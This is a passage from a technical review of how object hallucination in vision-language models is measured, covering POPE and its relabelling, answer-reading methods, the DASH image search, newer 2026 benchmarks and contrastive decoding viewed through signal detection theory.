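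For co-occurrence, they looked at images with a dining table and ranked the other categories by how often each appears with one. The top ten categories accounted for 56% to 66% of the invented objects, depending on the model, and the top thirty for 83% to 91%.

The figures fit the hypothesis, but they don't separate its two parts very well. Chairs and cups are common in COCO generally and also common around tables, so a model that invents a chair next to a table could be following either pattern. The polls help a little here. InstructBLIP did much worse on the adversarial set than on the popular one, which suggests that companions matter beyond their overall frequency, while MiniGPT-4 did only slightly worse. Nor did Li and colleagues retrain any model on different data, so what they found is a correlation. (Controlled experiments are a better guide to the causes of yes-bias.)

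A keyboard is reasonable evidence that a mouse is nearby, and it can help a model recognise a mouse half hidden by a coffee cup. The adversarial set contains only cases in which such evidence is misleading, so it measures the errors that relying on context causes but not the errors it prevents.

### Questions whose answer is "none"

Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, approached absence through ordinary questions such as "Where is the spoon?" They found that only about 0.4% of questions in existing collections of questions about images had an answer like "none", "nobody", "nowhere" or "zero". This figure excludes questions answered with "no", such as "Is there a spoon?", so the share of questions about absent things must be higher.

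To fill the gap, Lovenia and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions from image captions. When they asked it to write a question with a negative answer in a single step, human reviewers accepted only about half of the questions they checked, and 12% of the questions asked about an object that was in the picture. Splitting the task worked better. ChatGPT first listed objects that would suit the scene but that the caption didn't mention. The researchers put these objects into question templates written by people, and ChatGPT rephrased the result. Reviewers accepted 92% of these questions. They had to check them because a caption leaves out many things that are in the picture.

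The resulting dataset has about 29,500 questions. Lovenia and colleagues tested ten models on roughly half of them, together with some 3,200 older questions of the same type. GIT scored highest, giving exactly the expected answer 9.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% on questions about things that were present. Accepting any of the negative words raised GIT's score to 17.9%.

The scoring accounts for part of these very poor results. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that a model which answers "There is no spoon in the picture" gets no credit under any of their measures. The form of the question also matters, because "Where is the spoon?" presupposes a spoon and a correct answer has to reject that premise. On the newly written questions, one version of InstructBLIP gave the expected answer 5.1% of the time, whereas the InstructBLIP model in POPE correctly answered "no" for 83.5% of the random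 absent objects. The comparison is loose because the models and images weren't identical. Still, an overseer would do well to ask directly whether an object is there before asking where it is or what colour it is.

### Two people check the labels again

POPE treats COCO's annotations as the truth, but leaving a category unmarked amounts to answering "no" without giving a box. Neuhaus and Hein re-examined all 500 images and created a new set of labels called RePOPE. Two people decided together whether to label each object in the questions as visible, not visible, or ambiguous.

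Of the labels that said an object was present, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the labels that said an object was absent, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The number of questions behind each percentage follows from the totals that Neuhaus and Hein print:

| COCO's label in POPE | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (1,500 questions, shared by all sets) | 1,154 | 139 | 207 |
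| Absent, random set (1,500) | 1,476 | 5 | 19 |
| Absent, popular set (1,500) | 1,395 | 39 | 66 |
| Absent, adversarial set (1,500) | 1,358 | 33 | 109 |

Most of the wrong "present" labels were mix-ups between similar or related things. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. For the wrong "absent" labels, annotators had usually overlooked objects, such as people in the background or behind glass, chairs partly hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in a bowl of coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car.

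The omissions were much more frequent in the popular and adversarial sets than in the random one. This makes sense because an object that usually appears with the others in a scene is more likely to be there, perhaps half hidden, than one chosen at random. So the questions designed to be hardest for the models also have the least reliable labels. But there are too few label errors to explain the early results. According to COCO's labels, InstructBLIP wrongly said that 44.6% of the absent objects in the adversarial set were present, and only 9.5% of those labels were wrong or ambiguous.

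The true number of omissions may well be higher than Neuhaus and Hein found. To correct a false "absent" label, the two checkers had to find an object that the annotator had overlooked, and they could overlook it too. False "present" labels were easier to correct because the checkers only had to look at what the annotator had marked.

The errors also limit what a high score can mean. A model that agreed with RePOPE on every clear case would get 144 questions in the random set wrong under the original labels, and its score on the 226 ambiguous questions would depend on how its definitions compare with the annotators'. Its accuracy would be between 87.7% and 95.2%, and a model could only score higher by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. On the adversarial set, the range is 83.7% to 94.3%. Qwen3-VL-2B's scores of 92.1% and 87.6% lie inside these ranges. An imperfect model can get the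 same scores, so accuracy under POPE's original labels doesn't distinguish it from a perfect one.

### How many of the misses were real

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions, and tested 17 open models with both the old and new labels. InternVL2.5-26B missed 98 of 1,500 present objects (6.5%) under the old labels, but only 12 of about 1,180 (1.0%) under the new ones, averaged over the three sets. PaliGemma-3B's misses fell from 340 (22.7%) to an average of 156.7 (13.3%).

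The models are known to have been right in only some of the misses that disappeared. Neuhaus and Hein corrected some labels to "absent", so the model's "no" to those questions had been correct. They removed other questions as ambiguous, and nobody has shown that "no" was the correct answer to those. They don't report the two groups separately for each model, but their totals limit how large each group can be. On the random set, PaliGemma-3B answered "no" 1,829 times before the relabelling and 1,722 times after it, so 107 of its "no" answers were to questions that Neuhaus and Hein removed. Only 19 of the removed questions had the label "absent", so at least 88 of the 107 had counted as misses. Similar arithmetic gives limits for the rest.

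| Misses under the original labels | PaliGemma-3B | InternVL2.5-26B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 340 | 98 |
| Object was absent, so the "no" was correct | 105–116 | 64–88 |
| Question was ambiguous | 88–99 | 6–25 |
| Object was present, so the miss was real | 136–141 | 4–9 |

Most of the InternVL2.5-26B answers counted as misses were correct. PaliGemma-3B had many real misses, and nearly as many of its "no" answers were about things like teddy bears, where the right answer depends on what the person asking meant.

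False "yes" answers have the same problem. Augustin and colleagues inspected 137 cases in which PaliGemma answered "yes" on POPE and the label was "no". The object was present in 25.5% of them and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half were clear errors by the model. Label errors are concentrated in these cases, even though just 1.7% of all "absent" labels are wrong, because PaliGemma rarely answers "yes" when an object is absent and so disagrees with few of the labels. As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

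Correcting the labels can make a model look worse. On the random set, the number of false "yes" answers roughly doubled for most models, and for PaliGemma-3B it rose from 11 to 34. A model that mistook a scooter for a motorcycle had been marked correct under the original labels because the annotator had made the same mistake.

The corrected counts for three models, averaged over the three sets, show how differently they err:

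| Model | Correct "yes" | Misses | Correct "no" | False "yes" | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 1,023.0 | 156.7 | 1,495.7 | 53.0 | 13.3% | 3.4% |
| Ovis2-4B | 1,123.7 | 56.0 | 1,464.7 | 84.0 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 1,177.0 | 2.7 | 1,230.0 | 318.7 | 0.2% | 20.6% |

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO is a version of InternVL2.5-26B trained further on preferences between answers. It missed about 9 fewer objects than the original model but gave 104 more false "yes" answers. On the adversarial set, it answered "yes" for 31% of the absent objects. An overseer who receives only "no" answers would prefer it to the other two models, but one who has to follow up on every "yes" might find it too much work. Neuhaus and Hein rank the 17 models by F1, which puts Ovis2-4B first and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO last. InternVL2.5-26B dropped to tenth, from first under the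 original labels.

### How researchers read the answer

Scoring a model requires deciding what it answered. The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and search it for "yes" or "no". This fails when the reply contains neither, which Li and colleagues list among POPE's limitations. In tests by Augustin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave valid replies for only 77.5% of the images in POPE.

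An evaluation can instead skip the text and compare the scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next token. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) describe a problem with this method in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*. While trying to reproduce a published method for reducing hallucinations, they measured a higher baseline for the unmodified model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, than the papers they wanted to compare it with. They examined their evaluation code and found that the result depended heavily on which tokens it compared.

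The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 contains four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", since a capital letter or a preceding space makes a different token. One way to read the answer is to compare only the two lowercase tokens without a space. Jayakumar and Thilak recorded the first token the model produced for each of the 9,000 questions. It was the capitalised "Yes" with a space 3,893 times and the capitalised "No" with a space 5,107 times. The two lowercase tokens never came up, so comparing them may not show which answer the model would give.

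They then read the same answers by comparing all eight tokens, which agrees with what the model writes. On the adversarial set, the two methods gave these results:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial set | Two tokens compared | Eight tokens compared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 1,438 | 1,174 |
| Misses | 62 | 326 |
| Correct "no" | 658 | 1,318 |
| False "yes" | 842 | 182 |
| Miss rate | 4.1% | 21.7% |
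| False-yes rate | 56.1% | 12.1% |
| F1 | 76.1% | 82.2% |

The model's behaviour is identical in both columns. With two tokens, it appears strongly biased towards "yes" and seems to miss almost nothing. With eight, it appears to answer "yes" slightly less than half the time and to miss more than a fifth of the objects that COCO's annotators marked. The F1 scores differ by only 6 points, which hides most of this difference. An overseer who wants to know how many objects go unreported would get answers that differ by a factor of five, depending on the method.

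The two-token comparison gave "yes" whenever the model wrote "Yes", but it also turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". It changed 81% of the misses and 50% of the correct "no" answers, so the two unused tokens may carry some information about whether the model was leaning toward "yes" or "no".

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the test on four other models. Using LLaVA-1.5's eight token numbers on two models with different vocabularies gave an F1 of zero, as if these models had never correctly answered "yes". Searching the text failed for InstructBLIP, which then appeared to answer "yes" every time. Looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary worked for every model and gave F1 scores between 80% and 92%.

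It's unclear how many published results have this problem. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set. The baselines for this model range from 73.54% to 82.07%, and none of the papers explains how the answers were read. Five of the six claim improvements smaller than the 6.13 points that the reading method alone can produce. The improvements may all be real, since the papers may have used a sound method throughout. Jayakumar and Thilak ran their main test on a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights, so their own baseline isn't directly comparable either.

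The scores behind the answer could be somewhat useful to an overseer. In a separate run, Jayakumar and Thilak measured the gap between the scores of the best "yes" token and the best "no" token. The gap averaged 1.48 when the model correctly said "no" and 0.96 when it missed an object, so a narrow gap is a reason to doubt a "no". But the standard deviation within each group is about 0.7, so the groups overlap a lot, and many misses have gaps as wide as those of correct answers.

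### What eighty common categories can show

A balanced poll is good for detecting a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything, as LLaVA did in 2023. With corrected labels and a sound method of reading the answers, it also gives a usable miss rate for everyday objects in ordinary photographs. But the best models now miss too few objects for the poll to measure their miss rates precisely. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO missed 3 of 1,187 objects in the adversarial set. If the questions were independent, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.7%.

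The poll covers only 80 categories, most of them very familiar to the models, and results can be much worse on other tests. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" for 97.3% of the absent objects in POPE, but for only 40.9% in DASH-B, a test that Augustin and colleagues assembled from images that had misled other models. The equal split between present and absent objects is also artificial, and the reliability of a "no" would differ where the object is nearly always absent.

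POPE also has no harder set for testing misses. Its three sets ask about different absent objects but the same present ones, and they aren't designed to vary how small, blurred or hidden the present objects are. The present objects may not be exactly the same in every copy, however. Jayakumar and Thilak counted 309 misses on the random and popular sets but 326 on the adversarial set, which shouldn't happen if the model receives identical questions.

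Worse, the present objects are all things that an annotator noticed, or thought they noticed. The person behind the glass is the kind of object a model might miss, but POPE counts that person as absent and rewards the model for saying "no". Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling recovered some of these objects, and their counts allow an estimate of how often models missed them. PaliGemma-3B missed between 27 and 32 of the 39 objects that COCO's annotators had overlooked in the popular set, or roughly three quarters, compared with about 12% of the objects they had correctly marked. Ovis2-4B missed between 16 and 21 of the 39, or roughly half, compared with about 4% of the correctly marked objects.

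These numbers are small, and the overlooked objects may belong to a different mix of categories. Still, people and models often seem to miss the same objects, presumably because the objects are hard to see. If so, asking a person to confirm a model's "no" catches fewer missed objects than their separate miss rates would imply.

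## Searches for images that draw a false "yes"

Polling a model about COCO's everyday objects won't reveal whether it mistakes bare mountainsides for a species of grouse. Augustin and colleagues built DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) to find such errors. Given an object and a model, DASH searches billions of web images for photographs that lack the object but for which the model still answers "yes" when asked if the object is present.

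False "yes" answers matter even to an overseer who has received a "no", because training a model to give fewer of them may make it miss more objects.

### Searching with descriptions and with synthetic images

DASH begins with 50 queries for each object, which come in two forms. In the first form, called DASH-LLM, a text-only language model (Llama 3.1-70B) describes 50 scenes that might suggest the object without showing it. Its instructions forbid naming the object or any part of it. For a fire engine, suitable descriptions include a fire station with bright red doors and protective gear hanging in a locker room. A person might make the same associations. The language model has no information about the VLM under test, so it can't target that model's peculiarities.

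The second form, DASH-OPT, uses synthetic images designed to fool one particular VLM. An image generator turns a set of numbers C (an encoded prompt and some random noise) into an image g(C). Augustin and colleagues start from one of the 50 descriptions and adjust C in 25 steps to reduce

L(C) = −log p_VLM("yes" | g(C), question) − log(1 − p_det(X | g(C))).

The first term falls as the VLM becomes more likely to answer "yes" to "Can you see an X in this image?" The second term uses OWLv2, a detector that accepts any object name, and p_det is its confidence that the image contains X. Without this term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to add the object to the picture. In one run for the object "pill bottle", the starting image showed slippers next to furniture, and the VLM gave "yes" a probability of 0.21. By the end, that probability was 0.87, while the detector's confidence was still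 0.00. The first term fell from 1.56 to 0.14, and the second stayed near zero.

A synthetic image that fools a model doesn't tell us much about real photographs, so DASH uses both kinds of query to search ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images:

1. For each of the 50 queries, it retrieves 20 similar photographs, or 1,000 per object.
2. It discards those in which the detector's confidence is above 0.1, and those to which the VLM correctly answers "no".
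3. For each photograph left, it retrieves 50 similar ones, skips near-duplicates, and filters them in the same way.
4. It merges similar groups into clusters.

The third step checks whether an error is systematic. If a model mistakes one photograph of beads for a leopard, the error could be a fluke, but it is a pattern if the model does the same with dozens of different photographs of beads.

The detector has to replace human labelling at this scale. In a sample that people checked, about 5% of the photographs did contain the object that the detector had missed. The strict threshold also discards many usable photographs, including any that mislead both the VLM and the detector.

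### Beads, boots and mountainsides

Augustin and colleagues searched for images that draw a false "yes" for each of 380 object classes. They used three open models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with Vicuna as its language model and the other with Mistral.

| Model | Images, DASH-LLM | Images, DASH-OPT | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
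| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

Together, the six searches found over 19,000 clusters and about 950,000 images, although a photograph found in more than one search may be counted more than once.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. PaliGemma answered "yes" to "fireboat" for pictures of police water cannons, and to "ptarmigan", a mountain grouse, for pictures of mountainsides. The second confusion may come from the several mountains called Ptarmigan Peak, although the researchers looked up some of the photographs and found that they showed other mountains.

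DASH-OPT also found stranger errors. PaliGemma answered "yes" to "leopard" for photographs of beads, in a search that started from a description of cracks in a rock. The existence of spotted beads called "leopard beads" may explain this, although the photographs showed other kinds. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna answered "yes" to "beehive" for portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. These explanations are guesses, since nobody traced the errors back to the training data.

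A poll built from the usual datasets would probably have missed many of these errors, even with questions about the right objects. PaliGemma falsely detected sausages in images of baobab trees and apples in images of colourful Wellington boots. Augustin and colleagues looked for the photographs most similar to these images in COCO's training set and in the 1.7 million images of Objects365, but none of those they found drew a false "yes". The searches found an average of about 500 misleading images per object for the rarest classes tested, and far fewer for the most common ones.

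PaliGemma's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Its developers had trained it on questions about present and absent objects in the form "Is X in the image?" When Augustin and colleagues used that wording on the photographs DASH had found for this model, it answered "yes" to only about 30%. When they asked "Can an X be seen in the image?", it answered "yes" to almost 90%. The training had evidently helped, but mostly for questions phrased the same way. The two LLaVA-NeXT models varied less between wordings. An overseer who relies on a published error rate should therefore use the same question that produced it.

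Many of the photographs also drew a false "yes" from models not used in the search. On average, 60% of them did so with one version of the Prismatic model, 18% with Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% with Llama 3.2-VL. PaliGemma, one of the three models used in the search, answered "yes" to 35% of the photographs found for the other two. Llama 3.2-VL gave only about a third as many false "yes" answers as PaliGemma, although the two recognised present objects about equally often in ordinary test photographs (80% and 81%). A larger language model hardly helped, as the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL did almost as well as the 72-billion one.

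### DASH-B and the selection effect

To compare other models, Augustin and colleagues made a smaller benchmark called DASH-B. They kept only photographs for which both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL had wrongly answered "yes", and two people confirmed that the object was absent. This left about 1,300 absent-object questions covering 70 objects. They added a similar number of photographs from Flickr in which the object is clearly visible.

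The last column of the table shows how reliable a "no" is, calculated from the two DASH-B rates for equal numbers of present and absent objects.

| Model | True negative rate, POPE | True negative rate, DASH-B | True positive rate, DASH-B | Reliability of a "no", DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.2% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
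| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% (valid replies only) | 77.0% | 95.7% | 94.7% |

LLaVA-OneVision gave far fewer false "yes" answers on DASH-B than PaliGemma2-3B or Ovis2-8B, but its "no" answers were less reliable because it missed more objects that were present. An overseer who ranked these models only by false "yes" answers would therefore put the most trust in the wrong model's "no" answers.

The photographs in DASH-B were chosen because models fail on them, so these are not everyday error rates. Augustin and colleagues had picked Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL as the hardest models to fool, yet by design both got every absent-object question wrong, so their true negative rate is zero. (The paper prints it as 1.0, evidently a mistake.) Similarly, the 40.9% for PaliGemma2-3B applies to photographs that had already fooled at least three other models. Its rate on ordinary photographs is likely to be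 much higher, as it is on POPE. Another problem is that the reliability figures in the table combine unusually hard absent-object questions with easy questions about present objects.

Rare errors matter when someone uses a model to search a large collection. Suppose a birdwatcher has a million photographs, ten of which show a ptarmigan, and the model gives a false "yes" to 0.1% of the rest. The search will return about 1,000 pictures without the bird, many of them perhaps of mountainsides. Dismissing these is a nuisance, but the birdwatcher won't see any ptarmigan that the model missed, because it will be among the roughly 999,000 photographs that the search didn't return.

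### Fewer false "yes" answers, more misses

Augustin and colleagues then tested whether training on the images they had found could correct a model. For each object, they trained PaliGemma-3B on 200 photographs from DASH with the answer "no" and 400 photographs of the object with the answer "yes". They held out one cluster per object from training to see whether the improvement would carry over to a new kind of misleading image.

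The researchers did this twice. In the first version, they took the photographs of present objects from a web search. In the second, they replaced these photographs for the Objects365 classes with ones from Objects365.

| Correct answers | Before training | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" on the held-out clusters | 0.0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| "Yes" on ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
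| "Yes" on COCO | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| "Yes" on Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |

(The zero in the first row is by design, since DASH had selected these images for fooling the model.)

The first version improved the most on absent objects, but its miss rate on Objects365 rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the web photographs showed the objects prominently, while objects in Objects365 are often small. A model trained on prominent objects could learn to answer "no" when it sees only a small one. The second version supports this explanation, because using more typical photographs raised recall above its original level. But it lost about 20 points on the held-out clusters, so the trade-off remained. A developer who measured only hallucinations would have preferred the first version, even though an overseer would have had more reason to doubt its "no" answers.

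On DASH-B, the second version raised the true negative rate from 26.4% to 45.9%. Its effect on recall is less clear because two tables give different figures for the original model. In one, recall rose from 86.4% to 90.0%. The other lists the original model's recall as 97.7%, which would mean that the training lowered recall by nearly 8 points. Accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%, as did the scores for captions and general questions.

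### A familiar object with a part missing

The models tested on DASH-B are now old. Three tests from 2026 cover newer models, but none includes any released after the middle of that year.

For *MissingBench-Verified*, the researchers removed an expected part from the object in each of 118 images, mostly with an image-editing model, and people checked the results. The ten VLMs could answer that the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original images, they gave one of the two "visible" answers between 93.2% and 98.3% of the time. On the edited images, only "not visible" is correct. The table shows six of the models.

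| Model | "Not visible" (correct) | "Hard to see" | "Clearly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of the ten, but it answered "clearly visible" least often. It chose "hard to see" for 40% of the missing parts. That is still a false claim, but an overseer would probably treat it with more caution than a confident "yes". A test that allowed only "yes" or "no" might have ranked the models differently. With only 118 images, each score has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points.

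The researchers gave three models tools to crop images and adjust their contrast. This raised the share of correct answers from 70.3% to 75.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 47.5% to 51.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but didn't raise it for Qwen 3.5 Plus. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2, which was correct 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. A model previously fine-tuned on similar but easier images scored only 42.5%, so that training didn't seem to carry over.

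Telling the models that an object detector had failed to find the part had more effect. When they received this simulated report before answering, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 66.1% and Kimi K2.5 from 58.5% to 72.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. When the report came after a first answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved to 82.2%. The paper treats the remaining errors as a sign that the models keep relying on their expectations.

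But a detector's failure to find something is often weak evidence. The researchers also ran two real detectors on the images. At its default threshold, OWLv2 found the part in only 47.4% of the original images and correctly reported nothing in 83.8% of the edited ones. If half of the images showed the part, a report of nothing from OWLv2 would be correct 83.8 / (83.8 + 52.6), or 61%, of the time. For the other detector, YOLOE, the figure is 51%, barely above the 50% of images assumed to lack the part. Giving such a report little weight may therefore be reasonable. The researchers also used the simulated reports only on edited images, where they were always right, so we don't know how many correct "yes" answers the same models would have abandoned after a mistaken report.

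### Disguised questions

The search in DASH changes the image and keeps the question simple. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, altered both. Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many automatically altered inputs until something breaks. The alterations here are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and they include irrelevant text, appeals to authority, stickers around the picture and changes of artistic style. Another adds text before the question that denies a likely misreading of the image.

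An algorithm tries combinations of these alterations on part of the benchmark and keeps those that cause the most hallucinations. The average prompt became about 17 times longer. Like DASH-B, this method deliberately searches for failures, so its results have the same selection effect.

The benchmark also has a standard version without alterations, and its existence category is the closest to absent-object questions. The percentages are the share of answers scored as hallucinated.

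| Model | Existence category, standard version |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% |

The score counts answers that match a wrong answer listed by the annotators, so these aren't pure false-yes rates. It agreed with human judgements only 74% of the time across the whole benchmark. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than GPT-5, a much larger and newer model. Zhou and colleagues note that long answers are more likely to count as hallucinations because a single unsupported detail is enough, which may explain part of the gap. The category seems to have about 200 questions, so the differences within the GPT-5 series amount to a few answers.

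With the alterations, the hallucination rate over all categories, which also include questions about facts and misleading instructions, rose from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that there was no car in an image, but said there was one after a change of style and a distracting prompt. This shows that a correct "no" can depend on how someone asks, but the example was picked as an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

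### Several images at once

An overseer may also want to know whether an object is absent from every image in a set. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on 3,484 multiple-choice questions about sets of images. Some questions are about whether any image in the set contains an object, and others are about which image contains it.

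For the questions closest to POPE's adversarial set, the researchers chose images that lack the object but contain things that usually appear with it, or that an automatic measure rates as similar to it. GPT-5 answered 88.6% of these existence questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5%, compared with an average of 51.9% for all models. The questions were multiple-choice, so subtracting these accuracies from 100% doesn't give a false-yes rate. When the objects were present but small or partly hidden, GPT-5's accuracy was 78.4%, about ten points lower than on the misleading images. GPT-5 may therefore have more trouble with objects that are hard to see than with absent objects that seem likely to be there.

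Accuracy was much lower for larger sets of images. With eight images, GPT-5 answered 55.3% of the existence questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.4%.

The researchers also compared two ways of asking whether an object appears anywhere in a set of images. They either showed a model all the images at once, or asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Asking separately was more accurate for every model in the comparison, even though one false "yes" makes the combined answer wrong. If a model gives a false "yes" to 5% of images, and the errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 34% of sets of eight. Asking separately also gives the overseer a "no" for each image, which is easier to check than a single "no" for all eight.

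## Experiments that alter the decoding, the attention or the image

When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on misleading photographs, one version gave far fewer false "yes" answers but missed more objects. It may have become better at telling present objects from absent ones, or just less likely to answer "yes" whether or not the object is present.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates these two explanations. It assumes that a model gathers some amount of evidence for the object from each image and answers "yes" when the amount exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from image to image, but is higher on average when the object is present. Two numbers then describe the model:

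- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-yes rate)
- c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-yes rate)]

The hit rate is recall, or one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for present and absent objects, and is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart. The value c measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive if the model is biased towards "no" and negative if it is biased towards "yes".

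With the corrected POPE labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has a hit rate of 99.8% and a false-yes rate of 20.6%. The z values are 2.84 and −0.82, so d′ is about 3.7 and c about −1.0. PaliGemma-3B has rates of 86.7% and 3.4%, which give a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about +0.35. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO therefore distinguishes present from absent objects better than PaliGemma-3B, but it came last of 17 models on F1 because its threshold for answering yes is very low.

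The formulas also predict the effect of moving the thresholds. If PaliGemma-3B's threshold were lowered until it missed as few objects as InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, it would answer "yes" for about 46% of absent objects. If InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's threshold were instead raised until its false-yes rate was as low as PaliGemma-3B's, it would miss about 3.3% of present objects, compared with PaliGemma-3B's 13.3%.

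These predictions assume that the evidence is normally distributed and varies equally for present and absent objects. Equal variation is doubtful, since some present objects fill the frame and others are half hidden. If the evidence varies more for present objects, raising or lowering the threshold moves the calculated d′ slightly in the same direction, so a small change in d′ doesn't prove that discrimination has changed. d′ is also imprecise when the hit rate is high. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO missed only about three objects, and its d′ would be 4.0 with one miss and 3.4 with six.

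### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding is a popular way to reduce hallucinations without retraining a model. It rests on the idea that a model invents objects because of habits from its training, such as expecting a mouse next to a keyboard. The method tries to measure these habits and subtract them:

1. The model processes the original image and question and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.
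2. It does the same with an altered input that should make it rely more on habit.
3. The software combines the two sets of scores as (1 + α) × original − α × altered, usually with α = 1.
4. A "plausibility constraint" discards every token whose original probability is less than a fraction β of the likeliest token's, usually a tenth.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention.

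Suppose a desk has a keyboard but no mouse, and the model is asked whether there is a mouse. Its margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", is +0.5, so it wrongly favours "yes" (the numbers are invented). If noise obscures the image and the model falls back on learned associations, its margin might rise to +1.5. The combined margin is then 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer changes to "no", as intended. But the model might instead treat the noisy image as empty, with a margin of −2. The combined margin is then 2 × 0.5 + 2 = +3, and the false "yes" becomes more confident.

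### More accurate because it says "yes" more often

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the noise mostly had this second effect. On POPE's random COCO set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions about the original images and 28.2% about the noisy ones. In one example, the model counted four uncut fruits, then three, two and none as the noise increased. Because the answers about noisy images lean towards "no", subtracting them pushes the result towards "yes".

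Half of the questions are about present objects, so the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers that Yin and colleagues report are enough to calculate the other rates. The adversarial questions in the table are about images from GQA.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-yes rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, plain decoding | 87.1% | 23.7% | 2.1% | 2.7 | +0.7 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 2.5 | +0.2 |
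| GQA adversarial, plain decoding | 80.9% | 15.1% | 23.1% | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 8.7% | 35.3% | 1.7 | −0.5 |

On the COCO set, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly quadrupled the rate of the errors it was meant to prevent, "yes" answers about absent objects. Accuracy rose only because the model had leaned towards "no" and now missed fewer objects. On the GQA set, where the model already leaned slightly towards "yes", the same shift towards "yes" lowered accuracy. Averaged over all three COCO sets, accuracy was 85.6% with VCD and 85.5% with plain decoding.

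Yin and colleagues then tried two crude tricks unrelated to hallucination. One asks the model to answer "yes" if possible, and the other forces a "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO set, the second trick reached 89.6% accuracy, one point higher than VCD.

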